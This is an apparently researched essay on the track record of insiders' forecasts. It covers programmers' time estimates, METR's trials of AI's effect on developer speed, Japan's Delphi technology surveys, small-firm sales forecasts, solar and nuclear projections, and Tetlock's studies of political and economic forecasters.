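Jørgensen and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which programmers who had done more work of the same kind gave somewhat more accurate and less optimistic estimates. But all 20 programmers in this experiment had extensive relevant experience, and they still claimed far more precision than they had. Experience may improve forecasters' estimates more than it improves their sense of how wrong those estimates could be.

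Jørgensen and colleagues also tested ways to spot an optimist in advance. They compared the programmers in pairs and found that the one who was more optimistic on the first three tasks was also more optimistic on the last two in 68% of pairs, against 50% by chance. The more confident programmer was the more optimistic in 61% of pairs, so a confident manner is, if anything, a reason for doubt. A questionnaire about explaining good and bad events, which psychologists use to measure general optimism, identified the more optimistic programmer in only 53% of pairs. In a separate group of students, the one with the most pessimistic questionnaire score made the most over-optimistic forecast of an exam mark. With so few people these percentages are rough, but they suggest asking an insider for her past estimates and ignoring how cheerful she seems.

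Those students also became less optimistic as the exam approached. At the start of the term, 16 of the 25 expected an A or a B. Just before the exam 10 did, and only five did while waiting for their marks afterwards. Nine of the 25 got one. They may have raised their expectations early on to make themselves work harder, or they may have learned how well they were doing. Either way, the timing of an insider's forecast matters, because two equally realistic engineers can give different forecasts if one spoke a year before launch and the other a week before.

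Past estimates should come from written records. A year after the programming tasks, Jørgensen and colleagues asked the programmers how long the work had taken. Eight of the 18 who replied answered from memory, and the rest made a new estimate. In both groups the answers averaged about twice the true time, perhaps because people included activities that the original estimates had left out.

### What programmers expected AI to save them

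A programmer has much less to go on when she estimates how much a new tool will speed her up than when she estimates a familiar job, because she has done many similar jobs before. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial of such forecasts about new tools between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers of large public software projects, who had contributed to their project for an average of five years.

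The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then chose at random, for each task, whether they could use AI. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to forecast the result.

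Here are the forecasts and the result for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' own estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 2% to 39%, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but a saving of 24% is well outside that range.

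The developers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they used AI. But they expected AI to speed them up, and it slowed them down. Their experience with their own code did not help them predict the tool's effect. Developers who had used Cursor before the trial were slowed down about as much as the others.

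Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. They had used it for many hours but had never seen the same task done both with and without it, so nothing had contradicted their impression. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to confuse with taking less time. The belief may have prolonged the slowdown, because a developer who thinks AI is helping will keep using it where it doesn't help.

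Outsiders did worse than insiders here. The economists and machine-learning experts expected a time saving of almost 40%, even though METR had told them about the trial and the projects and offered them money for accuracy. They may have started from the wrong reference class. Most earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers faster, but several had used simple invented tasks or counted lines of code, which AI can increase without getting more done.

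Becker and colleagues found some evidence for five causes of the slowdown: the developers' optimism, their deep knowledge of the code, the size and complexity of the projects, AI's lack of context that nobody had written down, and its unreliability. The developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI produced. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to later models, or to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well save time.

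One of the 16 developers gave another reason for caution in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. He says he had not submitted tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI, or large open-ended ones, though AI might have helped more with those. He also thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

### Why there is no good figure for today

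METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, concluded that the experiment could not give a reliable answer, mostly because more developers were now unwilling to work without AI.

Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had kept back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. Others declined to take part at all. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Keeping tasks back could make the experiment understate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time for four of them and save 5% on the other six. If she keeps back the four, the experiment will find a saving of 5%, though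 AI would save her 23% over all ten.

The remaining tasks had problems too. One developer finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI. Others started an AI agent on one task and worked on something else while it ran, so they found it hard to report how long the first task had taken.

METR (2026) reports its results as changes in the time a task takes, so "a speedup of -18%" for the returning developers means that tasks took an estimated 18% less time. The confidence interval for that figure runs from −38% to +9%. For the new developers the change was −4%, with an interval from −15% to +9%. METR presents both results as some evidence that AI now saves time, but both intervals include zero, so the figures alone don't settle whether it does.

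METR thinks that developers probably gain more from AI now than they did in early 2025, and that the true savings are probably larger than its estimates. Part of its case is that the tasks and people missing from its data are those expected to benefit most from AI. The rest comes largely from conversations with participants, whose impressions the first trial had shown to be unreliable. Developers' refusal to work without AI is better evidence than what they say, because refusing cost them money, but they might also have refused if AI only made the work more pleasant.

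TFD (2026), a blogger, re-analysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated that AI made the work 6% faster overall. The estimate was 12% for tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% for the others. This is weak evidence that developers had some idea of where AI would help, even if they expected too much from it. But TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks, chose one that made the difference larger, and did not estimate how much of it could be due to chance.

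METR has since tried other methods, including a survey of 349 technical workers published in May 2026 (METR, 2026). The median respondent said that AI tripled their speed. Respondents also said that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR's trial measured a slowdown during a period that included March 2025, though the survey covered different people and this question asked about value rather than speed. METR hopes to survey the same people again and compare their forecast for 2027 with what they say then, but even a perfect match would only show that their impressions had grown as they expected.

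METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR tentatively suggests that they lowered their answers because they knew about the earlier trial. If so, seeing how wrong such impressions can be makes people more cautious. METR concedes that its staff may have lowered their answers too far, or may do work in which AI helps less.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem of people choosing their own tasks. METR gave everyone the same task, making an AI training program run faster, and randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it can't show how much time AI saves in total, or whether the first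 trial would now come out differently.

Self-reports have become far more extreme. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the company's best internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the employees' answers as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into answering the informal polls and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

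The 12 and the 1.9 measure different things, so they could both be right. If an engineer does half of her work 12 times as fast and the other half at the old speed, the whole job takes about 54% of the original time (0.5 + 0.5/12), which makes her only 1.8 times as fast overall. When an insider reports a huge gain from AI, it helps to know what share of the work the gain applies to.

### Base rates to start from

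The table gives a starting point for each type of claim. A reader can use the rates for clinical trials in place of an insider's probability, and apply the overruns to her estimates of cost or time. An average overrun is a poor guide to any single project, since some finish close to the estimate and others cost twice as much.

| The insider's claim | How such claims turned out | Main weakness of the figure |
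|---|---|---|
| My trial will close on time | 13% did (27% of closed trials in the register) | A day late counts as late |
| My trial will recruit in full | 43% did (54% in the register) | One patient short counts as a failure |
| My treatment will show a benefit | 43% did | Only 104 trials |
| This transport project will cost so much | Rail 45% over on average, bridges and tunnels 34%, roads 20% | Sample not random; counted from the decision to build |
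| This software project will cost so much | About 30% over on average | From a review published in 2003 |
| This small programming task will take so long | Typically 16% longer; within 10% of the estimate only 15% of the time | 20 programmers, five tasks each |
| AI will speed up my programming | 19% slower in early 2025; no reliable figure since | 16 developers, with models now long out of date |

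## Checking the record of people forecasting their own industry or discipline

Those rates come from people forecasting work that they did or ran themselves. An insider who forecasts her whole industry controls much less of the outcome. Such forecasts also have no public register like the one for clinical trials. The closest substitute is a set of national surveys, mostly Delphi surveys, in which governments have asked thousands of specialists whether and when particular inventions will arrive.

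### Experts who rate themselves highly

Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, used two of these surveys, from Germany in 1993 and Austria in 1998, to test whether the people who know most about a technology are also the most optimistic about it. About 3,200 people answered the Austrian survey, according to *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003), a report from FISTERA, a European foresight network. They rated their own expertise on each proposed innovation, then judged its chance of becoming reality within 15 years, how new and desirable it was, and whether Austria could lead the world in researching it or making money from it.

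Tichy found that optimism rose with self-rated knowledge. Among those who rated themselves highest, people working in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration. Their optimism was strongest about whether the innovation would happen, how new it was and who could lead in exploiting it. Tichy attributes the optimism to the experts' involvement in the work and their tendency to underestimate how hard it is to make an invention practical and get people to adopt it. The extra optimism of the business experts fits that explanation, but it could also come from a financial motive or from hopeful people choosing to go into business.

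Forecasts were most optimistic for the least pioneering innovations and for organisational ones. This gives some support to the idea that insiders are most likely to predict too early a date for work they already know how to do.

But Tichy compares experts' forecasts with one another, not with what happened. If top-rated experts give each of a group of innovations a 70% chance, everyone else gives them 50%, and 70% of them arrive, then the top experts were right and the others were too pessimistic. Tichy concludes that survey organisers should mix specialists with people of other backgrounds. In *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997) studied a Japanese survey from the early 1990s and advised nearly the opposite, that panels made up only of experts would be more reliable. Most of the survey's forecasts had years left to run when they wrote, so their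 advice can't be based on how the forecasts turned out either.

### What became of Japan's forecasts

Only a few researchers have gone back to check experts' forecasts about their own fields. In *The UK technology foresight programme*, Brandes (2009) assessed the experts' estimates in a British exercise. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) describes how researchers asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions. The predictions had been too optimistic, and many of the contributors had become disillusioned with the project.

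Japan has by far the longest record. It has surveyed experts about every five years since 1971, each time looking 30 years ahead, and panels of specialists have since judged which of the predicted developments have happened. Satoh, Taguchi and Kuwabara explain in *Japanese and German Technology Forecast Survey (Mini-Delphi)* that the German survey of 1993 was identical to Japan's fifth, so the Japanese record also covers half of Tichy's material.

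The table gives the panels' verdicts roughly 20 years after each survey, as reported in the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011).

| Survey | Year of check | Fully arrived | Partly arrived | Not arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
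| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

About 70% of the forecasts in these surveys came at least partly true, but that figure depends on a generous definition of "partly". Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, explains that a topic counted as partly realised if some of its content had come about, or if it had come about from some points of view but not others. On the fifth survey, the experts were right about 10% of topics if only fully realised topics count, and about 68% if partly realised ones are included.

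The panels didn't compare the expected year with the actual one, because it is often hard to say in which year something arrived, so these figures don't measure how many topics arrived on time. The first survey comes closest to a test of timing. According to NISTEP, the Japanese government institute that took over the surveys, the panels checked 530 of the survey's 644 topics, mostly those that experts had expected to arrive before 1991. By 1989, when most of these topics had at most a couple of years left, more than a third of the 530 had not arrived even in part. This suggests that the experts' dates were too early, but doesn't show by how many years.

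The share of topics that were fully realised fell with every survey, but this doesn't mean that Japanese experts got worse at forecasting. In the first survey, experts expected 24% of the topics to be realised fairly soon, compared with under 2% in the fifth. The later surveys also had more topics about a technology coming into wide use, which depends on society as much as on engineers. Panels tended to mark these topics as partly realised.

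Yokoo also reports that technical difficulty was the most common reason topics failed. In medicine, panels cited it for more than 75% of the failures. Cost was a major obstacle in energy, transport and construction, and social problems and weak demand mattered more in the first two surveys than in later ones. If experts mainly neglected adoption, as Tichy suggests, most of the failures should have been inventions that worked but that nobody wanted or could afford. The experts seem instead to have underestimated the difficulty of the research at least as often as the obstacles to adoption, though the panels were made up of specialists, who may find technical reasons easier to see.

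The panels said about 30% of the failed topics in the fourth and fifth surveys had failed for a different reason, which was that another technology had met the same need first. In 1992, experts expected an international ISDN network, a digital telephone system, to link almost every country by 2004. It never did, and by then people were using the internet. The forecast correctly suggested that computers around the world would soon be connected, but it counts as a failure because it named the wrong method.

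In *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019) re-examined a forecast about medical devices five years later. They also found that the experts had expected some things that did not happen and missed others that did. Apreda and colleagues attribute this partly to experts' difficulty in thinking about a device's function apart from the particular device.

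Some forecasts were much too late. In Japan's sixth survey, experts expected scientists to clone livestock from an ordinary body cell in 2015. Scottish researchers announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the experts had answered. Yokoo suggests that reporting the middle answer hides the few people who see a breakthrough coming. Other forecasts were too early. Experts have predicted a later date for a way to stop cancer from spreading every time they have been asked. In the fifth survey, they expected a treatment to be in practical use in 2007. In the ninth, held in 2009 and 2010, they expected the technique in 2023 and general use in hospitals in 2032.

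### Owners forecasting their own sales

Sales forecasts are easier to check than forecasts of inventions, because the results arrive quickly and are measured in dollars. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, collected 18,060 sales forecasts from 6,594 American firms between 2019 and 2024. Nearly all the respondents were founders or chief executives, and half of the firms had no more than two employees. All the firms took payments through one large financial company, so Bloom and colleagues could compare each respondent's forecast for the next three months with that company's records.

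The forecasts were 16.3% too high on average. Bloom and colleagues divide each error by the midpoint between the forecast and actual sales, so a forecast of $118,000 is about 16.3% too high if sales are $100,000. Only 18% of forecasts came within 10% of actual sales, although owners in one round put their chance of doing so at 63%. Owners would have come within 10% slightly more often by repeating last quarter's sales. When they gave a lowest and highest figure, actual sales fell outside that range 39% of the time.

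Lowering every owner's forecast by 16% would barely improve accuracy. On the squared-error measure that Bloom and colleagues use, removing the average bias reduces the average score by 0.163², or about 0.027, from 0.812 to 0.785. Most of the error varies from one forecast to the next. Among 457 owners who made at least eight forecasts, one in ten was too high by 51% or more on average, and another one in ten was too low by 37% or more, so a 16% cut would make that last group's forecasts worse.

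The owner's own record is a better guide than the average bias. In this group, differences between firms accounted for 30% of the variation in errors. With about nine forecasts per firm, chance alone would produce about 11%, so lasting differences probably account for closer to a fifth, still several times what the average bias accounts for. The average bias also changed over time. It was 35% in early 2019, between 4% and 11% from spring 2020 until early 2023, and 27% the following winter, so a base rate measured in one year could have been badly wrong in the next.

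To test whether the optimism was sincere, Bloom and colleagues offered owners randomly chosen amounts, from nothing to $400, for a forecast within 10% of the truth. Even offers of $25 to $50 cut the average bias by more than half, and above $200 it almost disappeared. Owners may talk up their prospects to motivate themselves, their staff or their investors, and stop when it costs them money. Or unpaid owners may have rushed, since they spent about 50 seconds on the question, compared with about 110 for those offered $300 or more. The offers barely improved accuracy, though. Each extra $100 raised the share of forecasts within 10% of the truth by less than one percentage point.

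Prompting owners to look up their recent sales raised that share by two points, but those owners forecast no better in the next round, when they had to remember to do it themselves. Training exercises had no measurable effect, and neither did asking owners to imagine good and bad scenarios before forecasting.

### Analysts forecasting other people's profits

Stock analysts, who forecast companies' profits for investors, are only partly insiders, since they work in finance but not for the companies they cover. In *Equity analysts: Still too bullish* (2010), the consultants Marc Goedhart, Rishi Raj and Abhishek Saxena reviewed 25 years of forecasts for large American companies. Analysts had typically expected profits to grow by 10% to 12% a year, but actual growth was about 6%.

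The error depends on how far ahead the analyst is looking. Scott Richardson, Siew Hong Teoh and Peter Wysocki showed in 2004 that analysts tend to forecast too high a profit at the start of the year and lower their forecasts as it goes on, often ending slightly below the profit the company announces. Checking only the final forecasts would therefore make analysts look pessimistic. A company that beats the last forecast looks successful, and the pattern was strongest where the company or its managers were about to sell shares.

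Conflicts of interest also seem to matter more when it is harder to blame anyone for an error. In 1998, Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols compared analysts at banks managing a company's share sale to analysts at other banks. The conflicted analysts gave more optimistic long-term growth forecasts and stock recommendations, but their forecasts of the next profit figures, which investors could check within months, were not generally higher.

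### Behavioural scientists forecasting behavioural science

Researchers can also be too hopeful about their own discipline. Bloom and colleagues asked other economists to predict how much the experiments with owners would improve accuracy. The economists expected gains at least twice as large as the real ones, and Bloom and colleagues admit they were overconfident too.

Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, gathered five studies in which 640 professionals had predicted the results of behavioral experiments. Many of the experiments tested "nudges", small changes, such as a reminder, meant to alter what people do without forcing them.

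| What the scientists predicted | Average prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra gym visits a week from a nudge to exercise | 2.5 | About 0.17 |
| Extra people per 100 getting a flu vaccine after text messages | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Extra people per 100 doing what a nudge encouraged, across 126 trials | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Points lost in a typing task when pay comes two weeks late | 71 | 25 |
| Chance that a published psychology finding will hold up when repeated | 54% | 32% |

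In all five errors, the scientists overestimated how well their field's methods and findings worked. In each of the three nudge studies, predicting that every nudge would have no effect would have been more accurate than their forecasts. Their predictions of which psychology findings would hold up had a Brier score of 0.31, worse than saying 50% every time.

The scientists' errors would need different corrections in different studies. The square of the average error measures the bias they shared, while the average squared error measures that bias plus their disagreement. For the gym visits these are about 5.4 and 6.0, so nearly all of the error was shared bias, and lowering everyone's prediction would have removed most of it. For the flu vaccines they are about 5.8 and 64. Most of that error came from the scientists disagreeing with one another, some of them by a wide margin, so averaging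 their predictions would have helped far more than lowering them.

In the study of 126 trials, Bowen also compared scientists by experience. Those who had run more than five such trials overestimated the effect by 2.2 percentage points, and those who had run none overestimated it by about 3.6. The difference could be due to chance, but it is the opposite of Tichy's result, in which people who claimed more knowledge were more optimistic. This may be because Tichy's experts rated their own knowledge, whereas Bowen's most experienced scientists had repeatedly seen how small the effects of real nudges were. An insider who has seen how many forecasts turned out may be a better guide than one who simply knows a lot.

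The scientists were predicting experiments that others had designed, so the bias can't come from wanting their own project to succeed. Bowen also warns that researchers tend to run experiments whose results are hard to guess, which would make any expert look worse. That could explain large errors, but not why the errors were all in the same direction.

### Solar power, where the experts expected too little

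Forecasts of solar power erred in the opposite direction. *The Economist* recounted in 2024 that the International Energy Agency, which advises governments of mostly rich countries, had projected in 2009 that the world's solar capacity would grow from 23 gigawatts to 244 by 2030. Capacity passed 244 gigawatts in 2016 and reached 1,419 in 2023. The agency's central projection assumed that governments would adopt no new policies, so it was not quite a prediction, though many readers took it as one. The agency also kept projecting slow growth after many governments had adopted such policies.

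The agency's analysts were insiders in energy, but few of them worked in the solar business. People who did forecast somewhat better. The closest 2009 forecast, 921 gigawatts by 2030, came from the campaign group Greenpeace, which produced its energy scenarios with a European trade association for renewable power. That forecast was still too low, even though both groups had good reason to be optimistic about solar.

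Specialists in the technologies themselves made the same kind of error about costs. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, published in PNAS in 2021, Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues compared forecasts that researchers had collected from experts in six energy technologies, including solar, with what the technologies cost in 2019. They also made forecasts using simple formulas that extend past trends, with data only from before each starting year. The formulas came closer than the experts did, but in almost every case both underestimated how far costs would fall.

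Solar insiders wanted the technology to succeed, and many of them depended on it for a living. On average they still underestimated it, so they were not optimistic by the definition used here.

### Why the direction differs

One popular explanation is unit size. Factories make millions of small, identical solar panels, so manufacturers get many chances to improve them and lose little on a bad batch. A nuclear reactor takes years to build and is often partly redesigned for its site. In 2020, Charlie Wilson and colleagues reported in *Science* that energy technologies with smaller units had tended to spread and get cheaper faster.

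Forecasts of nuclear power were too high, the opposite of the error in solar forecasts. In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency expected several thousand gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but the world had about 350 by then. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, which also need large plants. In Japan's surveys, experts' forecasts about computing and communications came fully true more often than those about energy and transport.

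Unit size can explain why solar grew quickly, but it doesn't by itself explain why forecasters got it wrong, because they could see that panels were small. They must also have failed to allow for unit size, perhaps because their experience was with power stations. Small units don't guarantee that forecasts will be too low, either. The behavioural scientists expected too much of a text message, which is about as small and cheap as an intervention can be.

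Learning curves offer a more specific explanation. Under Wright's law, derived from aircraft costs in the 1930s, a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. For solar panels, the drop has been roughly 20%. The International Energy Agency projected growth from 23 gigawatts to 244 by 2030, or about 3.4 doublings, so a forecaster who trusted it would have expected costs to fall to 0.8^3.4, or 47%, of their 2009 level. Capacity actually reached 1,419 gigawatts by 2023, about 5.9 doublings, which implies costs at 27% of the 2009 level. Even a forecaster who knew the exact learning rate would have greatly overestimated costs because she underestimated growth. Cheaper panels also attract more buyers, which lowers costs further, so an early error about either growth or cost adds to the error in the other.

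A failure to allow for learning would not fully explain why the experts expected costs to fall too little. Meng and colleagues tested formulas with learning built in, and these did better than the experts but still underestimated how far costs would fall. Meng and colleagues suspect that policies and markets changed in ways that past trends could not have reflected.

This complicates a third explanation, that forecasts are too optimistic when a technology depends on regulators and customers. Solar power depended heavily on both. German law guaranteed solar producers a high price for their electricity from 2000, and Chinese authorities later helped manufacturers to expand. Customers were easy to win over because electricity from a panel works in the same sockets as any other. Nuclear power, by contrast, faced public opposition and tighter safety rules, and demand for electricity grew more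 slowly than planners had expected. Dependence on governments and customers makes a forecast less certain, but whether it proves too optimistic or too pessimistic depends on what they decide.

The solar and Japanese forecasts were also worded differently, which makes their records harder to compare. The Japanese experts usually had to predict a particular invention. In 1992, for example, they expected large solar cells made of amorphous silicon, a cheap thin-film material, to turn more than 20% of sunlight into electricity by 2004, a forecast Yokoo lists among the failures. The world's solar capacity grew enormously anyway, mostly using crystalline silicon. A forecast of total capacity can come true even if a forecast about one material fails because another overtakes it. Insiders could therefore overestimate most of the technologies that might achieve a goal while underestimating overall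 progress toward it.

Solar is also famous because it did so well. Old forecasts for a technology chosen for its success will tend to be too low, and those for an abandoned technology will tend to be too high. Meng and colleagues reduce this problem by looking at six technologies, but they could only use ones with both expert forecasts and later cost records, which leaves out any that never reached the market. The Japanese surveys are less affected because the experts wrote down their topics before anyone knew which would succeed.

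## Choosing between insiders, outsiders and a trend line

A reader who distrusts an insider's forecast can ask someone outside the field or extend a line through past figures. Neither is necessarily more accurate. The economists in METR's first trial made worse forecasts than the programmers, and the formulas for energy costs were more accurate than the specialists but erred in the same direction.

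The longest tests of whether expertise makes forecasts more accurate come from politics and economics. Most of the specialists in those tests study events rather than take part in them, so they have less to gain from a hopeful forecast than the head of a start-up does, but also less private information.

### Twenty years of political forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test, described in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. From the mid-1980s to 2003, he collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. A typical question offered three possibilities, such as an economy growing faster, more slowly or at the same rate, and the expert divided 100% among them. Some questions were in the expert's specialty and others were outside it. Tetlock compared the answers with simple rules, such as giving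 each possibility a one-third chance, always giving the base rate, or assuming that the latest trend would continue.

In Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts struggled to forecast their own subject more accurately than experts from other fields did. They also struggled to beat base rates when forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic figures. Journalists often summarise this by saying that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject that summary in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). They also say the book did not show that forecasting more than five years ahead is futile, because it had no data on forecasts that long.

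Comparing specialists with other experts is more useful than comparing them with chimpanzees. If a specialist on Iran forecasts Iranian politics about as accurately as a specialist on Brazil does, her much greater knowledge of Iran hasn't improved her forecasts.

How the experts thought affected their accuracy more than what they had studied. Tetlock used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's labels: "hedgehogs" explain most events with one big idea, while "foxes" combine many smaller ones and change their minds more easily. Foxes were more accurate. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions within their own specialty, perhaps because they knew enough to explain away any evidence against their idea. Experts the media often consulted also tended to be more overconfident, so press coverage may favour less reliable forecasters as well as more extreme ones. One way to spot a hedgehog is to ask an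 insider whether she can name anything that could make her predicted date wrong by ten years.

### Nuclear weapons and national borders

Few old long-range forecasts can be scored. Many were too vague, as the grant-maker Open Philanthropy points out, and others depend on information that is no longer available or reliable. But Tetlock asked a few precise questions in 1988 and 1997 that ran for up to 25 years, and by 2022 he and his colleagues could check the answers.

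Thirteen participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible border changes, through war, negotiation or secession. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better, for people who had worked on each subject and for well-educated generalists.

| Subject | Specialists | Generalists | Always giving the overall base rate |
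|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | About 0.08 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | About 0.13 |

Everyone beat the base rate, even though nobody could have known that rate in advance. Specialists forecast clearly better than generalists on questions about nuclear weapons, but not on questions about borders, where the small difference could easily be due to chance.

In their reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), Tetlock and colleagues list the forecasts for individual countries. Specialists gave Pakistan and North Korea, which both went on to test nuclear weapons, just over a 70% chance of getting them within 25 years, while generalists gave them just over 50%. Specialists gave lower chances than generalists to most of the countries that could have built a bomb and didn't, such as Saudi Arabia (6%, against 14%). Their worst miss was Iran,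 which they gave a 52% chance.

The specialists' advantage was larger in longer-range forecasts. When a country that went nuclear was randomly paired with one that did not, specialists gave the first a higher probability 98% of the time in five-year forecasts and 97% in 25-year forecasts. The generalists' figure fell from 93% to 89%.

Tetlock and colleagues had considered whether specialists might exaggerate the spread of nuclear weapons, since it makes their subject seem more important. Specialists and non-specialists both overestimated the spread, but specialists did so less. A professional interest in a danger doesn't always lead people to overstate it more than others do.

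Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, suggests that expertise helps when events follow a pattern that is regular but not obvious. For example, a country needs particular materials, skills and political motives to build a bomb, and a specialist knows to look for them. Expertise would help less in predicting border changes, because their causes vary from case to case. If Treisman is right, an engineer's forecast of when a factory will produce a new chip deserves more trust than her forecast of which governments will restrict its export.

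Specialists also did better on a check that can be done before the outcomes are known. If an event has a steady 20% chance of happening in any five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Most people raised their estimates too little as the period grew, and the nuclear specialists came closest to the formula. Readers can apply the same check to an insider who gives probabilities for several dates, though the chance of a breakthrough may change over time.

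This evidence is still thin. There were only 15 nuclear specialists, they spent about a minute on each country, and only three countries changed status. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance of doing well. They warn that the result may be a fluke.

A good score can also mislead when the event is rare. In 1997, nuclear specialists gave an 11% chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within 25 years, while the other forecasters gave 18%. None was used, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had been.

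### Practice and scorekeeping

The first superforecasters, generalists picked for their past accuracy, came from a competition that IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, funded from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters gave probabilities for about 500 questions on world affairs, such as whether a country would leave the euro by a certain date, and could revise them as news came in. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and each year put the most accurate 2% into teams.

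In their 2015 book *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that about 70% of superforecasters kept that status the next year, far more than luck would produce. Superforecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than ordinary volunteers were about events 100 days away. They scored well on reasoning tests, but they also differed in method, starting from base rates, looking for evidence against their own view and revising their forecasts often, usually by small amounts.

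Most of the questions closed within a year, so the tournaments are weak evidence of how well superforecasters can predict events 20 years away. The superforecasters also competed mainly against other volunteers rather than specialists in each question's subject. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025) brought specialists and superforecasters together to discuss threats to humanity, including AI, but neither group changed the other's forecasts much.

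In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) found that the confidence of volunteers in the Good Judgment Project roughly matched their accuracy.

Professional economists have done much worse. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, American economists estimate the probability that growth and inflation will fall within various ranges. Campbell and Moore's *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2024) analyses 16,559 of its forecasts made since 1968. On average, the economists were 53% confident of being right, but they were right 23% of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). Even when they were 100% confident, they were wrong about a third of the time. Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's summary, *Study Results from University of California Berkeley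 Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), reports little evidence of optimism. The economists therefore needed to give wider ranges rather than gloomier forecasts.

Both the economists and the volunteers found out what happened, so feedback alone can't explain the gap. But the tournament also gave the volunteers a running score for their probabilities. The economists see the growth figures, but *Minimizing Errors or Surprises?* (2024) points out that they don't have the complete history of their own errors, so they may not know how large those errors usually are. The economists' task was also harder, because they had to choose the right range for inflation rather than answer yes or no.

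How much wider the ranges should be depends on how far ahead the economist is forecasting. In *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed compared economists' squared errors with their stated uncertainty. One to two years ahead, the squared errors were two to four times as large as the stated uncertainty implied, so the ranges needed to be about 1.4 to 2 times as wide (the square roots of those ratios). At less than three quarters ahead, the economists were, if anything, too cautious. These estimates are rough, and for inflation they are compatible with no overconfidence. Campbell and Moore, using a different method, found more overconfidence than Del Negro did.

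### When a simple rule does as well

Researchers can also compare specialists' forecasts directly with a trend line. In *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues gave 86 teams of social scientists just over three years of monthly figures on 12 aspects of American life, including life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias. The teams forecast the figures for each month from May 2020 to April 2021. Halfway through, 120 teams used newer data to forecast the remaining six months.

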